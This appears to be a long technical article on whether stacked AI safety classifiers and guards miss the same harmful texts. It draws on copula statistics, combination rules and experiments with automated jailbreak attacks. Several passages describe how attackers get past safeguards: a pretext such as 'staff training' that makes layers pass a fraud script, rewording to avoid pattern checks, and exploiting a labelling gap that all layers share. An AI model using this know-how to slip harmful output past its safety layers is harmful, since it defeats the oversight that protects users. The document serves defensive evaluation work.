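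Statisticians use a function called a copula to describe how two scores' rankings are related, whatever each score's own distribution. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses several copulas to study pairs of medical tests. A Gaussian copula, which describes scores that follow a joint bell curve, has no dependence in the extreme tail unless the correlation is perfect. Under a Clayton copula, low scores are more strongly related than high ones. In one version of the Clayton copula, two layers that each miss a share p of harmful texts will both miss the same p/(2 − p) of all harmful texts.

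The table compares that version with a Gaussian copula that has a correlation of 0.5. The overall agreement is the same in both, with the layers putting two randomly chosen harmful texts in the same order two thirds of the time.

| Harmful texts missed by each layer | φ with a Gaussian copula | φ with a Clayton copula |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.50 |
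| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

If each layer misses 1%, the pair misses 0.13% in the Gaussian case and 0.50% in the Clayton case, almost four times as many. Lowering the thresholds makes the layers' misses more independent in the Gaussian case but not in the Clayton case. The Clayton pattern would fit a disguise that pushes both scores close to zero.

The usual summary of this pattern is the lower tail-dependence coefficient, the probability that one layer misses a harmful text given that the other misses it, in the limit as both miss rates approach zero. The coefficient is 0 for the Gaussian copula in the table and 0.5 for the Clayton copula. *Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores* (2025) uses it to describe whether two risk scores for breast cancer patients tend to be extremely low together.

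Tail dependence is hard to measure because there are few examples in the tail. In a test set with 10,000 harmful texts, a layer with a 0.1% miss rate misses about ten. *Copula Quadrant Similarity for Anomaly Scores* (2021), which compares anomaly detectors by their extreme scores, points out that estimates from a fitted copula tend to vary less than direct counts. But those estimates depend on the tail behaviour of the chosen copula. A developer who uses a Gaussian copula would therefore conclude that very rare misses are nearly independent, even if there are too few observed misses to tell.

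Thresholds can also be so high that the layers' differences don't matter. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave 800 attack prompts to a filter that looks for improbable text and to a probe that reads an early stage of the guarded model. Both had thresholds meant to block 1% of ordinary instructions, and neither blocked any attacks. Harmful answers therefore got past both on the same prompts, the ones the undefended model answered, so φ was 1. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that such a figure measures the layers' thresholds rather than their mechanisms.

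### The best rule for two scores

Separate thresholds also discard information. Suppose each of two layers gives a text a low, medium or high score. Harmful texts get these scores 10%, 40% and 50% of the time, and harmless texts get them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. The two scores are independent once we know whether the text is harmful. The likelihood ratio in the last column is the share of harmful texts with a given combination of scores divided by the share of harmless texts with that combination.

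| Scores from the two layers | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and high | 25% | 0.01% | 2,500 |
| High and medium | 40% | 0.18% | 222 |
| Medium and medium | 16% | 0.81% | 20 |
| High and low | 10% | 1.8% | 5.6 |
| Medium and low | 8% | 16.2% | 0.49 |
| Low and low | 1% | 81% | 0.01 |

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, implies that the best rule flags the rows of this table from the top down until it reaches the allowed false alarm rate. No other rule catches more harmful texts at the same false alarm rate.

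If both layers flag only high scores, the any-flag rule flags "high and low" but passes "medium and medium", even though two medium scores are stronger evidence of harm. The next table compares several choices of separate thresholds with a rule that uses the first four rows.

| Rule | Harmful texts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any-flag, both layers flag only high scores | 25% | 1.99% |
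| Any-flag, one layer also flags medium scores | 5% | 10.9% |
| Any-flag, both layers also flag medium scores | 1% | 19% |
| Confirm, both layers flag medium and high scores | 19% | 1.00% |
| Flag if either score is high or both are medium | 9% | 2.80% |

To get misses below 9% with separate thresholds, the developer would have to accept 10.9% false alarms instead of 2.80%. The joint rule is also easy to implement. If low, medium and high count as 0, 1 and 2, it flags every text whose scores total at least 2.

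Barreno and colleagues apply the lemma to combinations of classifiers that output only yes or no. They prove that if those outputs are independent given the label, the any-flag and confirm rules are both among the best possible rules. So in the example, the any-flag rule does badly because each layer reduced its score to yes or no before the system combined the results.

If the outputs are not independent, even the any-flag rule and the confirm rule can be poor. In one of Barreno and colleagues' examples, a strong classifier catches 70% of positive cases with 20% false alarms, and a weak one catches 42.5% with 40% false alarms. The likelihood ratio is 3.75 when only the strong classifier flags an input, but 3.25 when both do. When the strong classifier flags an input, a flag from the weak one is therefore slight evidence that the strong one is wrong, and neither rule can use it that way.

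The next example shows how much a joint rule can help when scores are continuous. Each layer alone misses 5% of harmful texts at a 1% false alarm rate, and the scores follow bell curves with the same spread for harmful and harmless texts. The developer adjusts the thresholds to keep the total false alarm rate at 1%. The correlation in the table is between the two scores among harmful texts, and it is the same among harmless texts.

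| Rule | Misses at a correlation of 0 | Misses at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 5% | 5% |
| Any-flag | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Confirm | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| One threshold on the sum of the scores | 0.05% | 1.2% |

In this symmetrical case, the sum of the scores puts texts in the same order as the likelihood ratio. With real classifiers, the developer has to estimate the best rule from held-out labelled examples. If the outputs are yes-or-no, each added classifier doubles the number of possible output combinations, and many of these may never appear in the data. Barreno and colleagues handled 20 classifiers in under a minute but estimated that 30 would take more than 12 hours. They were also unsure how well their method tolerates errors in the estimates.

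*Boolean Combination of Classifiers in the ROC Space* (Khreich, Granger and colleagues, 2010) likewise reports that searching a broader set of yes-or-no rules did significantly better than flagging when any classifier flags or only when all of them do, especially with limited and imbalanced training data. For two safety layers, a weighted sum of the scores is a simpler place to start.

### A low threshold followed by a second opinion

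A cascade uses a low threshold on a first layer that needs little compute and sends the texts it flags to a better second layer. If the second layer then decides alone, neither layer's ranking of texts changes, and the cascade is the confirm rule with two different thresholds. If the system instead averages the two scores, as Anthropic's production system does, it also reorders the texts that reach the second layer.

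In their earlier cascade of two text classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the two thresholds on different data. They chose the second classifier's threshold so that it alone would flag 0.1% of the public WildChat conversations. They set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal attack tests, and it sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. Most of those conversations were harmless, but escalating them only added some computation unless the second classifier flagged them too.

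Mastrianni and colleagues' mammography data show the effect of setting the first threshold too high. The researchers calculated what the results would have been if an AI system had cleared some images before a radiologist saw them.

| AI threshold | Cancers the AI passes to the radiologist | Cancers missed in total | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 24% | 23% |
| Low | 98% | 24% | 22% |
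| Medium | 85% | 30% | 12% |
| High | 72% | 38% | 7% |

At the low threshold, the AI and the radiologist together missed hardly any extra cancers but also removed few false alarms. At the high threshold, they would have missed about 45% of cancers if their errors had been independent, but they missed only 38% because they tended to miss the same ones. Mastrianni and colleagues prove that, for the copulas they study, a higher correlation between scores on diseased cases always improves a confirm system like this one. The test set had only 119 images with cancer. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would keep the same standards after the AI had removed the easiest images, which Mastrianni and colleagues consider unlikely.

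Two thresholds on one score can be useful in a cascade if a different classifier handles the texts that score between them, as in Google's experiment with a probe and Gemini.

### Choosing thresholds for the whole system

Developers usually set thresholds on a sample of harmless text, and the false alarm rate may be different on other text. Cunningham and colleagues' single exchange classifier refused 0.1% of the WildChat conversations used for calibration, but only 0.038% of production traffic. Alotaibi and Ahmed set a probe's threshold to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of a set of harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones.

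Adding up the layers' separate false alarms can also give the wrong total. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards one at a time on those harmless prompts, the system refused 60% of the prompts at least once. With all seven running together, it refused 83%. Two of the safeguards change how the guarded model generates its reply, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. A developer who wants to limit total false alarms therefore has to set the thresholds with all the layers running.

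## Different training objectives

Changing a threshold doesn't change how a classifier ranks texts. A developer can get a second ranking from the same labelled examples by changing the training objective. The smallest change is to use a different loss. A larger change is to use a different target, so that one layer predicts whether a text is harmful and another predicts, say, the kind of harm. The largest is to change the learning problem, for example by modelling what harmless texts look like instead of separating them from harmful ones.

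Suppose a user asks for a realistic phone script in which a caller from a bank persuades a customer to read out a security code. The user says it is for staff training, and the model writes it. The developer's policy allows education about fraud but forbids scripts that a fraudster could use unchanged, so this exchange is harmful. But the annotators noticed the words "staff training" and marked most exchanges like this harmless.

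### Changing only the loss

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy, −log p, by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the layer assigns to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and an example at p = 0.5 keeps 25%, so training concentrates on the examples the layer is unsure about. A contrastive loss is computed from internal features. One version makes the features of examples with the same label more similar and those of examples with different labels less similar. Another uses no labels and makes the features of two altered copies of the same example more similar. In both versions, the developer then trains a small classifier on the features.

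Losses differ in how strongly a single odd example affects the model. Two layers with different losses might therefore stop sharing errors on texts with few similar texts in the labelled set, or errors caused by scattered wrong labels. But any loss that uses the labels rewards the same answers, so both layers learn to pass the bank script, whose label is wrong. An ideal classifier trained with focal loss ranks texts in the same order as one trained with cross-entropy, because its output always rises with the chance that a text is harmful. With γ = 2, it gives a text with a 10% chance of being harmful an output of about 0.31.

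In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the same image network on ImageNet eight times with each of nine loss functions. Accuracy ranged only from 77.0% to 77.9%, but the networks' wrong answers differed enough between loss functions to show which one almost any network had been trained with.

That difference was of little practical use, because ensembles that mixed two losses were hardly more accurate than ensembles that used one. Even the most similar pair of networks gave different answers on 13.9% of pictures. Kornblith and colleagues also let the eight networks for each loss vote, which removes much of the random variation between training runs. The groups for the two least similar losses then gave different answers on only 11.5% of pictures. If each of these groups erred on at least 20% of pictures, φ between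 them was at least 0.64.

Two more of their results suggest that networks make the same errors whichever loss they are trained with. Networks trained with different losses had similar features through the first two thirds of their stages and differed consistently only near the output. Combining two of the improved losses in one network brought no meaningful further gain, whereas altering the training pictures did. The networks also did badly on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a similar network got them wrong. No loss gave more than 4.8% accuracy there, so networks trained with any two of the losses must both have failed on at least 90% of the photographs.

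Contrastive training without labels is a bigger change, but it doesn't seem to remove the overlap either. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared eight networks trained this way with 24 supervised ones. Only the final classifier of each contrastive network had learned from ImageNet's labels. The test pictures were outlines, silhouettes and objects with the texture of something else. Error consistency, which equals φ when two error rates are equal, was as high between the two groups as within them. Both groups made errors much less consistent with people's, which suggests a human reviewer could be a more independent layer than another network.

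This need not conflict with Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' finding that a new objective lowered φ more than a new seed did, because the 24 ordinary networks had many different architectures, which also lowers φ. Both studies are consistent with a new objective helping about as much as a new architecture.

### Changing the target

Annotators can answer several questions about the same exchange, and each answer can become a target.

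| Target | Question | Answer for the bank script |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Is the exchange harmful? | No, according to the labels |
| Category | Which kind of harm is it about? | Fraud |
| Severity | How much damage could it do? | A lot, if someone uses it |
| Intent | What does the user want? | Training material, or a pretext for fraud |
| Compliance | Did the model supply what the user asked for? | Yes |

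A layer trained on harm labels learns to allow a fraud script described as "staff training". A layer trained on category labels isn't trained to make this exception, because the script is about fraud whatever its purpose. A false pretext is therefore no longer a reason for both layers to miss the same text. They still both miss text that neither can interpret, for instance if neither recognises a slang term for a security code.

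A layer that flags everything about fraud raises more false alarms, because it also flags real trainers, journalists and victims. A compliance layer is useless alone, because a good assistant complies with nearly every harmless request. A developer could instead flag only exchanges about fraud in which the model complied. This would avoid flagging refusals, but a harmful exchange would get through if either layer missed it, as under the confirm rule.

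Another possible target is whether an existing guard's verdict is correct. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that predict this from the verdict. If the guard passes a text and the second model predicts that the verdict is wrong, the system can treat the text as harmful, so better predictions lead to better decisions. Language models given examples in their prompts were more accurate than always trusting the guard, by 25.8 percentage points for the relatively weak Granite Guardian and 13.6 for a stronger guard based on GPT-OSS. Fine-tuned models improved results less consistently, and one based on Llama made them worse for two of the three guards.

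These gains don't show that predicting correctness makes errors more independent. A strong language model could classify the text on its own, then report whether its verdict matches the guard's. It would then improve a weak guard only because it is the better classifier.

Guards from different organisations also have different targets, because each organisation defines harm in its own way. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on harmful and harmless texts based on more than 150 safety policies and found that the guards specialised in different domains. The table shows two of these guards, LlamaGuard 2 from Meta and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published recall and F1 scores, assuming that each domain has equally many harmful and harmless texts.

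| Domain | LlamaGuard 2: misses | LlamaGuard 2: false alarms | WildGuard: misses | WildGuard: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media messaging | 64% | 10% | 15% | 39% |
| Law | 13% | 92% | 36% | 3% |

The two guards tend to miss harmful texts in different domains. If the domains were equally common and the guards failed independently within each, φ for their misses would be −0.13. Much of this apparent diversity may be the same effect as setting different thresholds for each kind of harm, because LlamaGuard 2 catches most harmful legal texts by flagging nearly all legal texts, and WildGuard's low miss rate on messaging also comes with many false alarms. Under the any-flag rule, the pair would block at least 92% of harmless legal texts.

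### Error-correcting output codes

When the labels include categories, a developer can regroup them. *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Dietterich and Bakiri, 1995) splits a problem with many classes into several yes-or-no problems. Every classifier trains on all the examples, but each learns a different two-way grouping of the classes.

With one harmless class and three kinds of harm, seven groupings are possible. In the table, 1 means that the classifier should answer yes.

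| Classifier | Question | Harmless | Fraud | Weapons | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any harm? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Fraud or weapons? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Fraud or cyberattack? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Fraud? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Weapons or cyberattack? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Weapons? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Cyberattack? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column, read from top to bottom, is the codeword for one class. Fraud is 1111000 and harmless is 0000000. To classify a new text, the system collects the seven answers and picks the class whose codeword differs from them in the fewest places.

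Suppose the annotators had correctly labelled the bank script and similar exchanges as fraud, but classifier 1 still misses the script. The answers are then 0111000, which differs from the fraud codeword in one place, from the harmless one in three, and from each of the other two in five. The system therefore picks fraud, correcting classifier 1's error. A code whose codewords differ in at least d places can correct (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. Any two codewords here differ in four places, so this code can always correct one error.

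If two of classifiers 1 to 4 miss the script, fraud and harmless are tied. If the system blocks ties, the script gets through only when at least three of those four miss it, assuming the other three classifiers are right. That happens 0.37% of the time if each misses 10% of fraud texts independently, but 10% of the time if they always miss the same texts, which is no better than using one of them alone.

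A plain harmful-or-harmless label allows no regrouping. A classifier that answers yes to both classes or to neither separates nothing. Training it to answer yes to harmless texts instead of harmful ones only swaps the answers, and the usual training methods make the same errors either way. In general, k classes allow at most 2^(k−1) − 1 useful groupings, which is one for two classes, seven for four and 511 for ten.

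Dietterich and Bakiri tested codes on eight tasks, including recognising letters and pronouncing English words. With decision trees, codes were significantly more accurate than a single many-way tree on six of the eight. On pronunciation, they got 74.3% of letters right, compared with 70.0% for the single tree. With small neural networks, codes did significantly better than one classifier per class on three of five tasks, but their advantage on letter recognition disappeared with the largest training set, of 16,000 examples.

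These gains require the classifiers to make fairly independent errors. Dietterich and Bakiri were surprised that they did, since every classifier had used the same data and algorithm. For decision trees, Kong and Dietterich (1994) found in *Why Error-Correcting Output Coding Works* that an important factor was the algorithm's nearly random behaviour near the root, where a tree makes its first splits. A different grouping can change those splits and therefore everything below them. Guard models fine-tuned from one pretrained model start with the same features whatever the grouping, so their errors would probably overlap more. Putting all seven answers on one shared network would save computation but increase the overlap further.

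Longer codes help in theory. *Ensemble Learning using Error Correcting Output Codes* (2021) derives bounds on the error rate that fall exponentially with codeword length, both for independent classifiers and for a limited form of correlation between them. But no code length helps with the bank script under the label the annotators actually gave it. That label makes the target 0 for all seven classifiers, so if they learn it well, they all pass the script.

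### Modelling normal traffic

An ordinary classifier learns what distinguishes harmful examples from harmless ones. An outlier detector learns only what harmless texts look like and flags anything sufficiently unusual. It can therefore catch a new attack that resembles none of the harmful examples, where an ordinary classifier is unreliable. But it also flags harmless texts that are rare, such as a question in an unusual dialect, and misses harmful texts that look ordinary.

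An outlier detector would probably pass the bank script, because companies often ask for training dialogues, and banks and security codes are common subjects. The detector's misses would overlap with an ordinary classifier's on harmful requests written in everyday language, but differ on those disguised in strange ways.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues built such a detector in *Trust The Typical* (2026). It converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, learns how acceptable prompts are distributed, and flags prompts that are far from the acceptable ones. They report state-of-the-art results on 18 benchmarks without training on any harmful examples, and up to 40 times fewer false alarms than specialised safety models. A detector trained only on safe English text also worked in more than 14 languages, presumably because a translation has nearly the same numbers as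 the original.

These results suggest that an outlier detector could be accurate enough to serve as a layer, but they don't include its φ with an ordinary guard. The "up to 40 times" figure comes from the best comparison, and a developer's own traffic may contain more unusual but harmless requests than a benchmark does.

Alotaibi and Ahmed give a reason to expect safeguards to be less independent than their different mechanisms suggest. They point out that if different mechanisms were enough for diversity, the most diverse of their seven safeguards should be the one that measures how odd a text's tokens are without using any model. But all seven protect the same language model, whose safe behaviour depends heavily on the first few tokens of its reply. An input that disturbs this behaviour is also more likely to mislead a probe or a filter that measures how probable a text is. A detector like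 that of Ganguly and colleagues would depend less on the protected model if it represents prompts with a separate model.

### Reading the policy

Annotators usually follow a written policy, but a classifier trained on their labels has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that instead take both the policy and the content as input, reason about how the policy applies, and classify the content. A developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

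Such a guard may flag the bank script exchange despite the labels, because the policy it reads forbids ready-to-use scripts even when it allows education about fraud. It can also misread the policy or fail to follow an argument. If the policy didn't mention ready-to-use scripts, the guard might let the exchange through, as every other layer does.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two guard models with general-purpose models and with Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI model that does the same job. In one test, a model had to apply several policies at once and got credit only if every verdict was right.

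| Model | All verdicts right | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (before further training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The figures for several policies look worse than they are, because a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. The comparison includes no classifier trained on labels, so it doesn't show whether such classifiers and reasoning guards miss different texts. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer who replaces one of two such classifiers with a reasoning guard may therefore get a more independent but less accurate layer.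 If the two classifiers each missed 5% with a φ of 0.5, and the new layer misses 10%, the new pair does better only if its φ is below about 0.33.

A reasoning guard also explains its decision, which can help a reviewer check whether it flagged a text for the right reason. In examples from *ThinkGuard* (2025), Llama Guard 3 named a category but gave no detailed explanation when it was fine-tuned only on labels. Written explanations aren't always reliable, though. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content that doesn't match the policy the model received.

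Safety Reasoner is too slow and takes too much compute to run on everything, so for biology and self-harm OpenAI uses it as a second tier behind fast topic classifiers, as in ChatGPT agent. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background, so users don't have to wait and the system can still intervene later.

The two tiers have different targets. A topic classifier only has to recognise that the bank script is about fraud, not judge whether "staff training" is a good excuse. But because the pair works as a confirm system, the different targets mainly reduce false alarms.

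### Do new objectives inherit old labelling mistakes?

A developer might change the objective and still train every layer on the same labeling mistakes. This happens if the new target is calculated from the old labels. If annotators record a category only for examples they marked harmful, the bank script has no category, and a category layer learns to treat it as harmless. Severity scores have the same problem if every example marked harmless automatically gets a zero.

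Asking annotators new questions about the same examples can help. Someone who marked a script harmless may still answer "fraud" when asked what it is about, because the narrower question leaves less room to excuse the content. The answers aren't independent, though, since a person who misunderstands a text may get every question about it wrong.

A written policy can give a guard information that wrong labels have lost, but only if the guard's training preserves it. OpenAI first trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' correct judgements. If a developer used the faulty labelled set for this step, training would penalise the guard each time it correctly flagged a script like the one for the bank, and teach it to find reasons for passing such scripts. The experts' judgements therefore need to be more accurate than the ordinary labels, or at least wrong about different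 texts.

Outlier detectors depend less directly on each label than ordinary classifiers do. For example, a detector might flag the most unusual 0.1% of training texts labelled harmless. If annotators mislabelled a rare and very unusual kind of attack as harmless, its examples may fall within that 0.1%, so the detector can still flag similar attacks, while an ordinary classifier would learn to pass them. The detector offers no such protection against mislabelled harmful texts that look ordinary.

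| Second layer | Can it catch harm that annotators mislabelled against the policy? | Can it catch harm that the policy doesn't cover? |
|---|---|---|
| Same labels, different loss | Rarely, if the mistakes are systematic | Rarely |
| Target calculated from the old labels | Rarely | Rarely |
| Target with new annotations | Often, if the new question avoids the mistake | Sometimes |
| Outlier detector | If the text is unusual | If the text is unusual |
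| Reasoning guard | If its training didn't repeat the mistake | Only if it goes beyond the policy |

Avoiding even some of the shared labelling mistakes can reduce joint misses more than any change of loss. In the earlier example, two layers with a shared labelling gap of 2 percentage points had a joint miss rate of 2.1%. If the second layer has an objective that lets it avoid half of that gap, and its other misses stay independent, the joint miss rate falls to about 1.1%.

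The developer can also run a guard that reads the policy over the labelled set and have people recheck the examples where its verdict differs from the label. Correcting any wrong labels would improve every layer trained on them, including those too small to read a policy.

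## Independence when an attacker adapts to the layers

Most of the correlations so far come from fixed collections of inputs, but an attacker who wants a fraud script can try one wording after another until one gets past every layer, and then keep using it. Two layers can have a φ of 0 on a test set and still barely slow them down, because φ averages over many inputs that the attacker never has to send.

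### The attacker chooses the mix

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the difficulty model to intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a network for break-ins. If attack x arrives with probability P(x), and detectors A and B miss it with probabilities θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), Littlewood and Miller's formula becomes

joint miss rate = Σ P(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

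The detectors determine θ_A and θ_B, but attackers determine P(x), and the miss rates and the covariance all depend on it.

The earlier estimate from Google's test of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash was that 2.7% of attacks get past both classifiers when the five types of attack are equally mixed. If an attacker sends only requests rewritten as stories, the estimate rises to 20.7% × 42.5%, or 8.8%, which is about three times as high. The layers still look more independent, with φ falling from 0.07 to 0, because the estimate assumes that misses within a single type are independent.

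Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack. Within a type, two detectors can't both miss a larger share of attacks than the better one misses by itself, so Google's classifiers together would let through at most 9.6% of an equal mix of types, and at most 20.7% if every attack were a story. A developer who can't predict the mix should plan around the worst type.

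They also distinguish three ways to make redundant systems differ. Separation keeps the development of the systems apart and can at best produce independence. Forced diversity requires the systems to use different methods but doesn't specify where they will differ. Tailored diversity makes each system strongest where the others are weakest. Changing a classifier's architecture is forced diversity, whereas giving more weight to an earlier layer's errors is closer to tailored diversity, as long as future attacks resemble those errors.

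An attacker gains most from a weakness that the layers share. In one of the paper's examples, breaking into several servers takes several times the effort if each has its own password, but hardly any extra effort if they all have the same defect. Layers trained on the same labelled set similarly share any gap in the labelling policy. In the earlier example, the gap covered 2% of harmful inputs and kept the joint miss rate at about 2.1%. An attacker who finds the gap can send only inputs that fall within it, which raises the joint miss rate to 100%.

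Some security researchers object that probabilities don't apply to deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini reply that probability describes the uncertainty of the defender, who doesn't know what is coming even though the attacker may. Alotaibi and Ahmed accept the model for accidental failures but think it doesn't apply to security, because an opponent who can see what the layers share will change the mix of attacks. Both positions imply that a joint miss rate is valid only for a stated set of attacks.

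### Near-independence without an attacker

Layers can be nearly independent on a fixed test set. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. One layer was a list of 174 hand-written text patterns, and the others were general-purpose language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the layers should have blocked.

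| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 0.43 |
| Pattern list and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | −0.02 |

These figures count a referral to a human reviewer as a catch. Counting it as a miss raises the median φ between judges from 0.34 to 0.43 and leaves the median for pairs that include the pattern list near 0. A judge from DeepSeek correlated with the other judges about as strongly as judges from one company did with one another.

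The pattern list is not trained on labels, so this result shows what a very different mechanism can do, not what a training method can. Its near-independence is also fragile. The list missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which its rules didn't target. On risky code collected by another team, where every layer missed most cases, pairs that included the list were about midway between full dependence and independence. Yang detected no correlation in the main test but could not establish independence, and warns that the result offers no assurance against an attacker who looks for actions that both layers miss.

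If an attacker words every action so that no pattern matches, only the judge can still catch them. The joint miss rate then rises from 1.3% to at least 10.5%, assuming the new wording doesn't make the judge's task easier.

### Three different quantities

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "two layers fail together" can mean several things once an attacker adapts. They distinguish the request, the harmful thing the attacker wants, from the particular text the attacker sends.

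| Quantity | What the attacker adapts to | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Co-vulnerability | Each layer on its own | Do the same harmful requests get past both layers? |
| Co-failure | Nothing further, since both layers read the same text | Do both layers fail on that text? |
| Stack residual | The assembled system | What share of harmful requests gets past everything? |

The formula that links φ to the joint miss rate applies only to co-failure. Suppose an attacker can word each of 100 requests to get past layer A and reword it to get past layer B, but each layer catches the texts that pass the other. Co-vulnerability is then complete and co-failure is zero. The stack residual could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how many of the requests can be reworded to pass both layers.

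Experiments on safety classifiers show a similar difference. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) used 49 harmful prompts altered so that one classifier scored them as safe. Llama Guard, which the alterations didn't target, still flagged 37 of them. In another test, the attack accounted for two classifiers at once, and both scored 11 of 20 prompts below 0.5. These two were closely related versions of one model, so adaptation explains only part of the difference. Leong found no clear evidence that a second classifier with a different architecture caught more, but four models are too few to rule it out.

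### An experiment with seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on one stack. They tested safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open language model from 2023 with weak safety training, and repeated the study on Llama 2 7B Chat, which refuses harmful requests more readily. For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated attack searched for a text that would get past a safeguard and make the model give a harmful answer. The attack had information about which safeguard was in place. They ran it three times against each safeguard and three times with no safeguard, then repeated everything with a different kind of attack that had about a thirtieth of the search budget.

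| Safeguard on Vicuna | How it works | Success of the main attack | Success of the smaller attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Token filter | Blocks unusual tokens, without using a model | 74% | 24% |
| Early probe | Reads an early stage of Vicuna | 75% | 21% |
| Middle probe | Reads a middle stage of Vicuna | 73% | 21% |
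| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation vote | Answers several altered copies and follows the majority | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | Classifies prompts and answers | 3% | 19% |

The guard model was the only layer that stopped most of the main attack, but the smaller attack got past it six times as often. A developer who had tested only the main attack would have greatly overestimated how well this layer worked.

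### Co-vulnerability and the repeated attack

A correlation between two safeguards should be compared with how consistently the attack succeeds on the same requests when nothing has changed. With no safeguard, the three runs on Vicuna had pairwise φ values of 0.564, 0.637 and 0.658, which average to a baseline of 0.620. The 15 safeguard pairs that exclude the guard model had φ values from 0.488 to 0.646. Five exceeded the baseline, but by at most 0.026, much less than the variation among the three baseline values.

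Some requests succeed more easily than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unguarded model, the average φ for these pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, the 71% reduction mentioned earlier. The safeguards weren't independent, but the experiment gave no evidence that any particular pair of mechanisms shared a weakness.

The two probes are the closest match to the methods for diversifying layers, because they learned from the same pool of examples and differed only in the stage of the model they read. They were also the most correlated pair, with a φ of 0.646, or 0.268 after the adjustment. This correlation doesn't show that shared training data made them fail together, because neither probe blocked any of the texts that the main attack finally chose against it. Their φ is essentially another comparison of two attacks on an unguarded model.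 The early probe also detected harm poorly. Its AUC was 0.64 for separating harmful from harmless prompts, but 0.87 for separating two collections of harmless ones. We would need two probes that each stop some attacks to learn whether shared labels make their misses overlap.

### Why the guard model looks independent

Pairs that include the guard model have much lower φ values, from 0.014 to 0.110. But the main attack got past the guard model in only 9 of 300 attempts, or about three in each run of 100. That leaves very little variation to correlate, so the low values don't show that the guard model complements the others.

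Suppose three requests get past the guard model and 74 get past another safeguard. If all three are among the 74, φ is 0.10. If only two are, φ is −0.03, so a single request changes whether the correlation looks positive or negative.

The guard model and the likelihood filter have a φ of 0.110. Their failure rates are 3% and 72%, which limits φ to a maximum of about 0.11. φ/φmax is therefore about 1, meaning the filter stopped almost nothing that got past the guard model.

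### Why inactive layers look perfectly dependent

To measure co-failure, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 texts, which they had collected from all the searches in one run. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of them. As noted in the discussion of thresholds, their φ was 1, because a failure here means a harmful answer from Vicuna and neither layer changed its answers. (If a failure meant only that a layer let the text pass, both columns would consist entirely of ones and φ would be undefined.)

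Their solution is to also score the unguarded model on the same texts. If the guarded model gets the same results, the safeguard had no effect.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | Texts blocked, out of 800 | φ with the unguarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 1.000 |
| Early probe | 0 | 1.000 |
| Token filter | 7 | 0.981 |
| Middle probe | 30 | 0.942 |
| Refusal prompt | 0 | 0.645 |
| Perturbation vote | 0 | 0.440 |
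| Guard model | 786 | 0.071 |

The last column predicts nearly all the correlations between safeguards. In 18 of the 21 pairs, φ was within 0.040 of the smaller of the two safeguards' values in that column. In the remaining three pairs, both safeguards changed the outcome, and φ was lower than this by 0.015 to 0.055. Most of the apparent pattern in the correlations therefore reflects how much each safeguard changed the outcome.

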